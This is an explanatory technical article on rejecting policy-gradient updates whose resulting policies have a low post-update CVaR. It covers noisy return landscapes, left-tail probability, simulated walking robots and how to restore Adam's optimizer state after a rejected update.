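# Rejecting policy-gradient updates by estimating the risk of the resulting policy

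## Why a single update can ruin a working policy

Post-update CVaR rejection is a safeguard for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Training makes many small changes to the program, and occasionally one of them turns a working version into one that fails. The safeguard tests each proposed change in simulation and rejects those that would make the program too fragile. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) proposed it, and *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) later compared it with other methods on the same four simulated tasks. Few other papers address it directly, and most of the evidence about both the problem and the safeguard comes from the 2023 paper.

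### Policies, returns and updates

In reinforcement learning an agent acts on an environment in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. The environment then supplies the next state and a number, the reward. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, the action is a list of torques for the motors, and the reward depends mainly on forward speed. One run from a starting position to a fall or a time limit is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. (Most training algorithms maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. When Rahn and colleagues measure how well a policy did, they use the plain total.)

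The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In this line of work it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters θ, the numbers adjusted during learning. Rahn and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, which have tens of thousands of parameters.

A policy-gradient update estimates the gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the expected return rises fastest, and moves θ a short way in that direction. The algorithm has to estimate the gradient because the exact one is an average over every situation the policy might meet. Many algorithms therefore keep a replay buffer, a log of past steps (state, action, reward, next state), and compute each update from a minibatch, a small random sample of that log. In the 2023 experiments, a minibatch held 256 entries from a buffer of up to a million. Another draw of 256 would have given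 a slightly different direction, and so a slightly different policy.

The algorithms also train a second network, the critic, which predicts future return. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) describes a version in which the update works out, for each state in the minibatch, which small change of action would raise the critic's prediction, and then shifts θ so that the policy's actions move that way. The update therefore raises the predicted return without running the new policy to check whether it still walks. Fujimoto and colleagues also point out that a gradient step on the critic reduces its error on one minibatch but doesn't guarantee a smaller error on states outside it. If the critic overrates a bad action, the next policy update can make that action more likely.

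Three algorithms recur in the experiments:

- **TD3** (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two critics and relies on the lower of their two predictions, to counter overestimation. It updates the policy less often than the critics.
- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) also learns from a replay buffer. During training its policy draws actions at random from a learned distribution, and the objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution broad.
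- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) collects fresh experience with the current policy, makes a few updates from it and then discards it, with a limit on how far the policy can move each time.

Each TD3 run in the 2023 experiments lasted a million environment steps and updated the policy every second step, for a total of roughly half a million policy updates. If one policy update in a thousand led to an accident, a run would have about five hundred accidents.

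### The four walking tasks

Studying single updates takes very many episodes, so Rahn and colleagues worked mainly in Brax, a physics simulator from Google Research. It runs many copies of a scene in parallel, and Freeman, Frey and colleagues report in *Brax* that it reaches millions of simulation steps per second on one accelerator chip. The four tasks are remakes of older benchmarks that the nonprofit Farama Foundation now maintains.

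In walker2d, a flat two-legged figure has to walk forward, and each action sets six torques, one per joint. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, each step earns a fixed point for staying upright, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso sinks too low or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The hopper has one leg and three joints and earns the same kind of reward for hopping forward. It can tilt much less before the episode ends, only 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), according to the foundation's *Hopper* documentation. Ant is a four-legged robot in three dimensions with eight joints to coordinate, according to the foundation's *Ant* page.

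Halfcheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs, has no such rule about falling. The reward is forward speed minus a torque penalty, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, every episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, whatever position the body ends up in. This difference helps identify where the failures come from.

The exact limits are those of the original tasks. Freeman and colleagues call their remakes "fairly faithful" and list differences. For instance, an action in their halfcheetah has seven numbers instead of six.

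### The return landscape

Fix the starting state, and let both the policy and the simulator be deterministic. The policy π_θ turns the first state s₁ into an action a₁ = π_θ(s₁), the simulator f turns the two into a second state s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and so on to the end of the episode. Given θ, only one episode is possible, and it has one return:

R(θ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Running the same policy twice gives the same return. Rahn and colleagues call the mapping from the policy's parameters θ to its return R(θ) the return landscape. One can picture it as a terrain where θ is the position, in tens of thousands of dimensions, and the return is the altitude.

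A training step applies an update rule u to the starting policy θ using a random minibatch X, which produces the policy u(θ, X). The return of this new policy, R(u(θ, X)), is called the post-update return. It is random only because X is random, since the starting policy, the simulator and the start state are all fixed, and SAC and PPO policies act deterministically when their returns are measured. PPO has no replay buffer, so for PPO, X is a fresh batch of experience from a randomly perturbed policy. If different minibatches lead to widely different returns, then the return must change sharply between policies that are within a single update of θ.

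Rahn and colleagues found many policies in what they call noisy neighbourhoods, where single updates lead to a wide range of returns even though the steps are tiny. With a learning rate of 0.0003, an update changes a robot's weights in the fourth decimal place, and the robot often walks about as well as before, as one would expect.

The first illustration compares two hopper policies trained with SAC that have about the same return. For each policy, two independently computed updates form the axes of a grid that extends three updates in either direction, and the plot shows the return of every policy on the grid. Another 10,000 post-update returns were sampled for each policy. The returns around one policy cluster near their mean, while those around the other have a thick tail of low values. The first policy hops upright and can be slower, while the second leans into a curved gait that is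 sometimes faster but falls more easily. An ordinary training curve plots only return, so the two policies would look about the same on it.

Zooming in on the landscape plot twice produced finer pictures that looked much like the original. This is weak evidence, since it comes from comparing one example by eye, but if the pattern holds generally, smaller steps alone will not get a policy out of a rough region.

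Across the three algorithms, Rahn and colleagues report many policies for which up to roughly 10% of single updates led to an unexpectedly poor return, a share they call the left-tail probability. They also ran PPO on four Atari games, where returns again varied a good deal after one update, but the distributions often lacked the distinct tail of failures seen in the walking tasks.

Jabs and colleagues measured the same quantity for PPO in 2026, with ten training runs per task. The standard deviation of the post-update return was about 106 on ant, 234 on hopper, 265 on halfcheetah and 799 on walker2d, so the spread also occurs outside the original team's runs. However, a few total collapses and a lot of mild variation can produce the same standard deviation, and telling them apart requires examining what happens within individual episodes.

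### What happens in a failing episode

Rahn and colleagues did this with TD3. They saved policies at regular intervals from 20 independent training runs. For each task, they randomly picked ten with a left-tail probability above zero, meaning the policies were already known to collapse after some updates. They applied single updates to each policy, ran the resulting policies and chose a pair of episodes. The successful episode had a return within 10% of the mean post-update return, and the failing episode had a return below 50% of the mode, the most common post-update return. Both policies in a pair are one small update away from the same parent, so their networks are nearly identical.

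For each pair, the researchers then plotted the failing policy's accumulated reward against the successful policy's at every time step. The curve follows the diagonal while both policies accumulate reward at the same rate. If the failing policy were simply a slower walker throughout, the curve would be shallower from the start.

Nearly all of the curves follow the diagonal, in some cases for hundreds of steps, and then abruptly turn horizontal. The failing policy earns reward at almost exactly the successful policy's rate until it makes one misstep. In walker2d the misstep is a fall, which ends the episode, and still images of one such pair of policies show the same gait until just before the fall. In halfcheetah, where nothing ends the episode, the agent gets stuck in a position that earns little or no reward, though it sometimes frees itself and resumes earning at the old rate. Ant and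 hopper show the same pattern, and a few of the failing policies collect negative reward after the misstep.

The thresholds guarantee a large gap between the two totals in each pair, but they don't guarantee that the gap appears suddenly, so the suddenness is a real finding. It rests on ten pairs per task, all from one algorithm and from policies selected for fragility. The pairs are good evidence of how policies fail, but they don't show how often this happens.

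The 50% threshold also misses many falls. If a walker earns reward at a steady rate, an episode counts as failing only if the fall comes in roughly the first half. A fall at step 700 of 1,000 still leaves the walker with 70% of the usual return.

### Why a tiny change can matter so much

A policy's actions affect the states it receives next. If a walking policy applies a slightly different torque at step 10, the leg is in a slightly different place at step 11, so the network receives a different state and produces a different torque, and this continues for a thousand steps. A sturdy gait damps these differences, but they can grow in a precarious one.

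Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, turned this intuition into a theory using the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ from the mathematics of chaos. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance apart separate roughly like e^(λt), while discounting scales the reward at step t by γᵗ. When λ is larger than −log γ, the separation grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect, and a change of size ε in the parameters can alter the expected return by an amount proportional to ε^p, where p = −log γ / λ is less than 1. Each halving of ε then reduces the effect by less than half, so the ratio of effect to ε grows without limit, and a policy-gradient method is trying to estimate a gradient that does not exist. At the common setting γ = 0.99, this requires only λ above about 0.01, which means small differences doubling every 69 steps or so. In a test on the hopper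 with randomly drawn network weights, the objective was almost a straight line along the estimated gradient at γ = 0.8, somewhat rough at 0.9 and jagged throughout at 0.99. The theorem describes a worst case, however (a task with constant reward has a flat landscape however chaotic the motion), and it covers episodes of infinite length. For finite episodes with differentiable physics, Wang and colleagues state that the objective is provably smooth. The theory therefore does not strictly apply to the episodes of Rahn and colleagues, which last at most 1,000 steps. But a smooth objective can still be very steep. At λ = 0.01, a difference that nothing damps grows about 22,000-fold over 1,000 steps, and for an algorithm taking steps of fixed size, a slope that steep is little different from a discontinuity.

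In the walking tasks, ending an episode when the robot falls also adds true discontinuities to the optimization problem, according to *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022). Suppose an episode ends when a walker's torso tilts past 1 radian. A walker whose tilt peaks at 0.99 radians may recover and collect reward for hundreds more steps, while a nearly identical one that reaches 1.01 gets nothing more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because halfcheetah has no such rule and its policies still collapse.

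The critic does not seem to be the only cause of these collapses, although a bad prediction from it can certainly produce a bad update. Rahn and colleagues trained a second set of policies by behaviour cloning, in which a new network learns to reproduce the actions of an existing TD3 policy without using a critic or reward. They then tested these copies with single updates of the imitation objective. Averaged over the four tasks, collapses were about as common as for the TD3 originals. However, a copy was not always as fragile as the policy it imitated. The correlation between their left-tail probabilities was 0.98 on halfcheetah and only 0.22 on walker2d, so two networks can earn similar returns and still differ considerably in how often a single update makes them collapse.

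In three TD3 runs on ant and walker2d, Rahn and colleagues also found long tails of low returns when they started episodes from states that the agent had visited during training. The fragility in these runs was therefore not limited to the fixed starting position, and it showed no clear pattern by when in training the agent had visited the state.

Running each new policy once and rejecting it if its return has dropped is therefore not enough. This check would catch an update that has already broken the gait, but it would miss one that leaves the policy walking well yet so close to failure that the next ordinary update may ruin it.

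Rahn and colleagues therefore propose checking what could happen one update later. Their algorithm takes the policy that a proposed update produces, applies many random updates to it, runs each resulting policy in the simulator and averages the worst returns, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If this CVaR is too far below the current policy's, the algorithm rejects the proposed update and keeps the current policy.

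## Measuring the risk that the next update carries

To find the fragile policies that the algorithm should reject, Rahn and colleagues try many possible next updates on each policy and look at how the returns spread out. A policy's own return isn't enough to measure fragility, because two hopper policies with the same return can respond very differently to an update.

### Trying a thousand next updates

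The procedure starts from a saved policy θ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random minibatch and compute one update from it, which gives a slightly different policy.
2. Run that policy once from the fixed starting position, for at most 1,000 time steps, and record the return.
3. Discard the new policy, go back to θ and draw another minibatch.

Rahn and colleagues do this 1,000 times for each policy they study. Each update starts from θ, so all 1,000 new policies are one step away from it. In ordinary training, the algorithm would draw one minibatch and continue from the resulting policy. The other returns show what could have happened with a different minibatch. One rollout per new policy is enough, since a second would give the same return.

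The 1,000 returns are samples of a random variable Y, the return after the update. We still need to summarize the distribution of Y in one or two numbers, and the obvious choices have faults that are easiest to see in an example.

### Standard deviation, skewness and left-tail probability

In an invented example, updating policy A produces a policy that returns 3,000 in 95% of cases and 500 in the other 5%. Updating policy B produces one that returns 2,800 in 99.5% of cases and 500 in the other 0.5%. A has a slightly higher mean post-update return (2,875 versus 2,788.5), but B collapses only a tenth as often, and its usual return is just 7% lower. Most people choosing between the two would probably continue training from B.

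The standard deviation measures how far returns typically lie from their mean μ:

σ = √E[(Y − μ)²]

It comes to about 545 for A and 162 for B, which ranks them correctly. But it can't distinguish rare collapses from mild variation. A policy whose returns follow a normal distribution with A's mean and standard deviation would fall below half its usual return after about 0.4% of updates, while A does so after 5%. This limits the later comparison between methods, because Jabs and colleagues give no left-tail probabilities.

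*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, instead of the standard deviation, because performance during training is often far from bell-shaped. For A and B that distance is zero, since both policies return the same amount after well over three quarters of updates. The interquartile range ignores the tails by design, and the paper measures the lower tail separately.

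Skewness measures asymmetry:

skewness = E[(Y − μ)³] / σ³

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large deviations much more weight, so a long tail of low returns makes the result negative. A has a skewness of about −4.1 and B of about −14.0. The safer policy gets the more alarming number: B's few failures lie many standard deviations below its mean, precisely because B's standard deviation is so small. Rahn and colleagues do report skewness, but they found it hard to interpret as a quantity and introduced the left-tail probability (LTP) to describe the tail more plainly:

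LTP_c(Y) = P(0 ≤ Y < c · mode(Y))

Here c is the fraction of the usual return below which an outcome counts as a failure, and it is one half in all the experiments. For A, the mode is 3,000, so the threshold is 1,500, and 5% of updates land below it. For B, the threshold is 1,400 and the LTP is 0.5%.

Real returns are rarely equal, so counting repeats won't find the mode. Rahn and colleagues instead sort the 1,000 returns into a histogram with 100 bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. They chose the mode because the mean may not reflect what the policy usually does. For instance, no update of A produces its mean return of 2,875.

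Setting the threshold as a fraction of the mode allows comparison between a policy that usually earns 1,000 and one that usually earns 5,000. Chan and colleagues divided their reliability measures by performance for a similar reason, having observed that variability tends to grow with performance. However, the LTP has no clear meaning for policies with negative returns, and the 2023 data included a few of these.

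With 1,000 samples, the smallest measurable LTP above zero is 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 37% of such measurements will contain no failures. A measured LTP of zero therefore means that collapses are rare, but it doesn't prove that they never happen.

### What 600 policies looked like

Rahn and colleagues applied these statistics to 600 policies, 200 each from TD3, SAC and PPO. They trained each algorithm in 20 independent runs that differed only in their random seeds, and saved ten policies at equal intervals in each run. The TD3 and SAC runs lasted a million environment steps, with the first policy saved at step 50,000 and the last at step 950,000. PPO learns more slowly per step, so its runs lasted 60 million steps. At 1,000 rollouts per policy, 600 policies require 600,000 rollouts, and the whole study used millions.

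They plotted each policy's mean post-update return against its standard deviation, skewness and LTP. Policies with about the same mean had very different spreads and tails, so the mean alone does not show how fragile a policy is. Some had an LTP of zero, so the roughly 10% found for others is the upper end of a wide range, not a typical rate.

Four pairs of policies that the researchers picked out to illustrate the contrast show how large it can be:

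| Task and algorithm | Steadier policy: mean (standard deviation) | More fragile policy: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, TD3 | 5,152 (442) | 5,142 (2,042) |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 2,241 (94) | 2,229 (922) |
| Hopper, SAC | 1,713 (117) | 1,721 (820) |
| Ant, SAC | 2,548 (536) | 2,609 (1,659) |

In each pair the means differ by less than 3%, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of three to ten. The gaits are also obviously different on video. The steadier halfcheetah stays close to the ground, while the fragile one keeps tipping up into the air and risks landing on its back, where it gets stuck. The fragile walker leans backwards, perhaps to take longer steps, and the fragile ant runs too fast to keep itself from flipping over. These pairs are hand-picked extremes, so they don't establish how common such differences are, but they show that an average over many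 updates can hide them.

Rahn and colleagues suggest that the steadier policy of such a pair should cope better with further training, and possibly with other disturbances once it is in use. The claim about training follows almost directly from how they measure steadiness. The claim about other disturbances is a conjecture, since the survey disturbed policies only with updates from the algorithm that trained them.

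The pattern might have been specific to Brax, so the researchers repeated the measurements on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, an older collection of simulated robots that runs on a different physics engine. Two tasks had a four-legged robot walk or run, and three had a humanoid stand, walk or run. The researchers tested only TD3 and SAC on these tasks. Policies with similar means again had a range of spreads and left tails. On the humanoid tasks, some distributions were skewed the other way, with a tail of unusually high returns, so an update can also improve a policy sharply by chance.

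The fixed starting position doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, since the smaller check on states visited during training also found long tails.

The LTP was less useful on the four Atari games (Qbert, Ms. Pacman, Breakout and Seaquest), where Rahn and colleagues measured ten policies from each of five PPO runs per game. The distributions lacked the distinct tail of failures seen in the walking robots, so the LTP often gave little information about them.

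One possible reason is that the formula compares every return with the most common one, which makes sense when there is one usual outcome and an occasional disaster. Suppose a game policy scores about 1,000 after 51% of updates and about 200 after 49%. Its LTP is 49%. If the split shifts to 49% and 51%, the mode becomes 200 and the LTP drops to zero, even though the policy has become slightly worse. In the walking tasks, failures usually come from an abrupt misstep in an otherwise normal run, so a single usual return is a more reasonable reference point.

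### Why low LTP can't be the test

LTP can mislead in a similar way even when there is one clear peak. Suppose a third invented policy, C, returns 400 after every update. It is useless at walking, and perhaps only shuffles a little and then stops. Yet its LTP is 0%, the best possible score, because no update takes it below half of its usual return.

An algorithm that accepted every update that lowered the LTP could therefore end up making the policy worse. The policy wouldn't have to become as bad as C. Suppose A's usual return fell from 3,000 to 900 while its failures still returned 500. Since 500 is more than half of 900, the LTP would fall from 5% to zero. Rahn and colleagues point out this weakness, which is why they base their test on something else even though they want a lower LTP.

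Any measure that compares a policy only with itself has this problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, study agents built on large language models and disturb them with noise, pruning (deleting parts of the network) or lower numerical precision. They call a policy robust if the probability that its return falls more than ε below its average disturbed return is at most β. Applied to single updates, this definition would class C as perfectly robust for any ε and β. Their theory also requires each update to raise the expected return by enough to outweigh the variation between disturbances, and this requirement rules out a slide towards C.

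Another option is to judge every policy against an external standard. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, perturb a policy's weights in random directions and record how far they can move before half of the resulting policies no longer solve the task. A policy solves the task if its return is at least halfway from that of an untrained network to that of the best method in the study. C would presumably fall below that threshold even with its weights unchanged. But this approach requires knowing in advance what a good return is. It also measures the distance at which failure becomes as likely as success, whereas A's problem is a 5% failure rate one ordinary step away.

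Rahn and colleagues chose conditional value at risk (CVaR), which stays in units of return. It is the average return over the worst α share of updates, so higher is better. (The α belongs to CVaR alone here and has nothing to do with the LTP's fraction c.) In the form that Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, use, it is an average of quantiles:

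CVaR_α(Y) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_β(Y) dβ

The β-quantile q_β(Y) is the smallest value such that at least a fraction β of the returns lies at or below it. The integral runs over the quantiles from the worst return up to the α-quantile, and dividing by α gives their average.

In practice nobody needs the integral. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, a paper on financial risk, give the natural estimate: sort the N sampled returns from lowest to highest, Y₍₁₎ ≤ Y₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ Y₍N₎, and average the first w of them, where w is αN rounded down:

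CVaR_α ≈ (Y₍₁₎ + Y₍₂₎ + … + Y₍w₎) / w

With 1,000 returns and α = 0.1, the CVaR is the average of the lowest 100. If a sample from A matched the stated percentages exactly, 50 of those 100 returns would be 500 and the other 50 would be 3,000, so the CVaR would be 1,750. For B, 5 would be 500 and 95 would be 2,800, so the CVaR would be 2,685.

| Policy | Mean return | LTP | 10% CVaR | 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
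| A: 3,000 after 95% of updates, otherwise 500 | 2,875 | 5% | 1,750 | 500 |
| B: 2,800 after 99.5% of updates, otherwise 500 | 2,788.5 | 0.5% | 2,685 | 1,650 |
| C: always 400 | 400 | 0% | 400 | 400 |

A has the best mean and C the best LTP. B has the best CVaR at both levels, because a high CVaR requires both a decent usual return and few collapses. CVaR also depends on how bad the collapses are. If A's collapses had a return of 1,400 instead of 500, its LTP would still be 5%, but its 10% CVaR would rise from 1,750 to 2,200.

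Some texts instead define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) uses this second definition and assumes a continuous distribution, for which the two definitions agree. They can disagree when many outcomes are tied. A's 10% quantile is 3,000, and none of its returns is higher, so the second definition gives the plain mean, 2,875, which barely reflects the failures. Acerbi and Tasche show that averaging exactly the lowest α share of returns avoids this problem.

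The 10% quantile alone, called value at risk in finance, would be an even worse choice. For A it is 3,000, the same as for a policy that never fails. It marks where the worst tenth of outcomes ends, and Acerbi and Tasche criticise it because it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in that tenth are.

CVaR doesn't always track the LTP either. Suppose an update raised A's usual return from 3,000 to 3,300 but also raised its failure rate from 5% to 5.5%. The 10% CVaR would rise slightly, from 1,750 to 1,760, while the LTP would get worse. An update can therefore pass if it improves the ordinary runs enough to offset some extra falls. Rahn and colleagues accordingly describe CVaR as a heuristic and judge their experimental results by the LTP.

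### How much of the tail to average

How many extra falls a higher return can pay for depends on α. Consider a policy that usually returns H, returns L when it collapses, and collapses after a share p of updates. As long as p is no larger than α, the definition reduces to

CVaR_α = H − (p/α)(H − L)

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. A smaller α gives each failure 1/α times the weight it has in the mean, or ten times the weight at α = 0.1. For A, one more percentage point of failures lowers the mean by 25 points and the 10% CVaR by 250. An update that caused this increase in failures would have to raise the usual return by several hundred points to keep the 10% CVaR unchanged.

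Once p exceeds α, the worst share α of outcomes consists entirely of collapses, so CVaR equals L. CVaR at a very small α can therefore miss improvements. A's 1% CVaR is 500, and it stays at 500 when A's failure rate is halved from 5% to 2.5%. At α = 0.1, the same improvement raises the CVaR from 1,750 to 2,375. However, the 1% level reacts much more strongly to rare failures. B collapses after only one update in 200, which lowers its 1% CVaR to 1,650 but takes just 115 points off its 10% CVaR.

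Rahn and colleagues compared three levels by ranking the policies of each Brax task and colouring a plot of mean return against LTP by rank:

- **α = 1** ranks policies by mean return alone, whatever their LTP.
- **α = 0.1** forgives some failures in a policy with a high return, but clearly favours the lower LTP among policies with similar returns.
- **α = 0.01** ranks a policy highly only if it combines a high return with a low LTP.

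They preferred a level of 0.1 for the rejection test, reporting that it best balanced robustness and performance in their experiments. They give no results for the other levels, so readers can't check the choice against published numbers.

An α of 0.1 is a plausible choice because measured LTPs went up to roughly 10%, and 0.1 is about the smallest α at which CVaR still responds to changes in the failure rate across that whole range. A smaller α also makes the estimate noisier because it leaves fewer returns to average, ten out of 1,000 at α = 0.01. The exact level hardly matters for choosing between A and B, since B has the higher CVaR at any α from just above 0.005 to about 0.57.

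### Randomness in the update and randomness in the environment

CVaR was already common in reinforcement learning before 2023, but it usually measures a different risk. In ordinary risk-averse reinforcement learning, a fixed policy's return varies between episodes because its environment varies. The ground may be slippery in one episode and dry in the next, or the same action may produce a different reward each time. CVaR is the average return over the worst α share of that policy's episodes.

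Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. Every step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 10. The shortest route crosses a red square whose reward is random, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. The red square's mean reward is therefore the same as an ordinary step's, but its reward averages about −54 over the worst tenth of visits. An agent that maximises the mean should take the short route, and one that maximises CVaR at a small α should take the longer one.

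Algorithms that use CVaR usually make it the goal of training. Tamar and colleagues showed how to estimate the gradient of CVaR from sampled outcomes and used it to train a risk-sensitive Tetris player. The usual method runs the current policy many times and computes the update from the worst α share of episodes. At α = 0.1, nine out of ten episodes contribute nothing to the update. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) are still working on ways to use those episodes. Post-update CVaR rejection does not change the training objective. TD3 still computes updates to raise expected return, and the algorithm uses CVaR only to decide whether to keep each update.

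Jabs and colleagues compare two distributions of returns. The first covers the returns that follow a given state and action under a fixed policy, which vary because transitions and rewards are random. The second covers the returns after different updates, where the spread comes from the learning process. They identify exploration noise, the random variation that an algorithm adds to actions during training, as another source of this spread, and switch it off so that only the choice of minibatch varies.

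A policy can carry little risk within its episodes but a high risk from its next update, or the reverse. In the deterministic simulations of Rahn and colleagues, the ordinary CVaR equals a policy's single return at every α. By that measure, the upright hopper and the leaning one carry about the same risk, and they differ only in what the next update might do. Conversely, an agent that has firmly learned the short route through the maze may keep taking it after almost any small change to its weights. In that case its updates carry little risk, but its episodes are still risky. In an environment with random events, a single rollout after each update would mix the two risks, and separating them would take several rollouts of each updated policy.

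The reliability measures of Chan and colleagues come closer to post-update risk. They apply CVaR to the final results of separate training runs, to repeated rollouts of a finished policy, and to the drops in return between consecutive evaluations within a single run. The last measure reflects damage from updates, but only those the run actually made, often with many between two evaluations, and it can be computed only after the drops have occurred. The post-update distribution is defined for a single policy and includes possible updates that training never makes, so an algorithm can compute it for a candidate policy before deciding whether to accept it.

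## Running the rejection test step by step

The rejection test compares the candidate's post-update CVaR with the current policy's. As Rahn and colleagues set it out, its inputs are a starting policy θ, an update rule u, a CVaR level α, a number N of trial updates per estimate and a tolerance δ. It then repeats these steps:

1. Make N separate trial updates to the current policy θ, each from its own random minibatch. Run each resulting policy once, record the return and discard the policy.
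2. Draw another minibatch B and compute the proposed update from it. This gives the candidate θ′ = u(θ, B).
3. Repeat step 1 with the candidate θ′ in place of θ.
4. Compute the CVaR of each set of N returns.
5. If the candidate's CVaR is at least (1 − δ) times the current policy's, make the candidate the new current policy. Otherwise, undo the proposed update and keep θ.

If Y_θ stands for the post-update return of θ, the condition in step 5 is

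CVaR_α(Y_θ′) ≥ (1 − δ) · CVaR_α(Y_θ)

This example reuses the invented policies A and B, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the current policy is A, whose CVaR is 1,750, then B must have a CVaR of at least 0.95 × 1,750 = 1,662.5 for the update to pass. B's CVaR is 2,685, so it passes easily, even though its usual return is 200 points lower. If the current policy is B, then A must have a CVaR of at least 0.95 × 2,685, or about 2,551. A's CVaR is only 1,750, so the algorithm rejects the update, although a comparison of mean post-update returns would have accepted it. An update from either policy to C, whose CVaR is 400, also fails.

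### Two updates ahead

In step 3, the algorithm simulates policies that are two updates away from the current policy θ. The first update produces the candidate θ′, and the second starts from θ′ and produces the simulated policy.

Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues use a simpler test in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2026). They run the old and new policies several times each and keep the new one if its average return is at least as high. If A itself returns 3,000 and B returns 2,800, this rule accepts the step from B to A.

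The test of Rahn and colleagues never uses the candidate's own return. The candidate is itself the product of one random update, so it may be one of the policies that fall over, and it can still pass if nearly all of its neighbours walk. This may not matter much during training, since the next accepted update replaces the candidate. But anyone who wants to stop training and use the policy should run that exact policy first.

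### What a rejection has to undo

By the time the algorithm rejects an update, TD3 has changed the policy, acted in the environment, added the experience to its replay buffer and trained its critics. Rahn and colleagues write that they revert "the networks and the replay buffer" to their state before the update. The networks are the policy and the two critics. TD3 also keeps slowly changing copies of them, called target networks, to compute what the critics should predict.

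Restoring the critics matters because they determine the next proposal. If only the policy were restored, the critics would keep learning, and the trial updates from one pass would no longer match those available in the next. That isn't necessarily worse, since more training might correct a critic that overrates a bad action, whereas restoring the critic after every rejection preserves the error. But full restoration is easy to interpret, because training continues as if the algorithm had never made the proposal.

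When the program undoes a rejected update, it must not restore the state of the random number generator. Otherwise it would draw the same minibatch and compute the same candidate, and it could keep rejecting that candidate forever.

The description doesn't mention the optimizer, the routine that turns a gradient into a change of the weights. Rahn and colleagues used Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. In the notation of Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, with η for the learning rate, one step is

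m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight (for a policy, the loss is minus the predicted return), m averages recent gradients, and v averages their squares. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, which hardly matters late in training. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In the 2023 experiments, β₁ was 0.9 and β₂ was 0.999.

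With β₁ = 0.9, a new gradient enters m with a weight of 0.1, which falls to 0.09 at the next step, then 0.081, and so on. These weights add up to 1, so only a tenth of the gradient's total effect on the policy comes in the step that introduced it. If the algorithm rejects that step and restores the network's parameters but leaves m as it is, the later steps can still apply the other nine tenths. They will do so if they pass the test and v stays about constant, moving the policy nine times as far in the rejected direction as the gradient's contribution to the rejected step.

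The gradient affects v, the average of squared gradients, for much longer. After 40 more steps, its contribution to m has shrunk to 1.5% of its original size, while its contribution to v is still at 96%. Since v is in the denominator, a large remaining contribution makes later steps smaller. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show both effects in *SPAM*, a paper on training language models, using a simulation with the same two constants. They inserted a single gradient of 10 into a series that averaged 0.1. The average m took about 50 steps to recover, and v was still elevated more than 200 steps later. The simulation involves only Adam's arithmetic, so it applies to reinforcement learning too, but it shows an extreme case. In a noisy region, an ordinary gradient can lead to a rejection.

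*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) gives the clearest argument for restoring these averages. It describes a supervisor for supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. After each proposed update, the supervisor measures the loss on a small fixed set of held-out examples. If the loss exceeds a running average of earlier measurements by more than a set amount, the supervisor restores the last accepted snapshot, which contains both the weights and the optimizer's state. The paper proves that a rejected update then affects neither the later training state nor the running average used for later decisions.

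The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption that the restoration is exact. It is useful mainly for specifying what a complete restoration includes. To test the supervisor, Or multiplied the gradients of an image classifier by 300 for ten steps, and the supervised runs recovered faster than ordinary ones. But Or didn't compare full restoration with restoring the weights alone, so the size of the added benefit is unknown. The case for restoring m and v rests on Adam's equations, which seem sufficient to me.

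Resetting the two averages to zero after a rejection would be simpler than saving copies, but the evidence on resetting is mixed. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) argues that old averages contaminate later updates when the learning target changes, and reports that periodic resets often improved an Atari-playing agent. But Ellis and colleagues found that resetting lowered their agents' scores on a set of ten Atari games, from 28.8% of human performance with ordinary Adam to 23.5%. A version that kept both averages and reset only the step counter t reached 65.7%. Neither paper studies rejected updates, and restoring the saved values avoids the dispute.

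Restoring them may take no extra work. Flax, a neural-network library, keeps a network's weights and its optimizer state in one training-state object, so saving a copy of that object saves both. The trial updates in steps 1 and 3 should also run on such copies, because otherwise every test would add 2N extra gradients to the optimizer's averages.

### Why filtering ordinary updates could help

Since the test can only refuse steps that TD3 proposes, filtering can work only if some ordinary updates happen to lead towards steadier policies.

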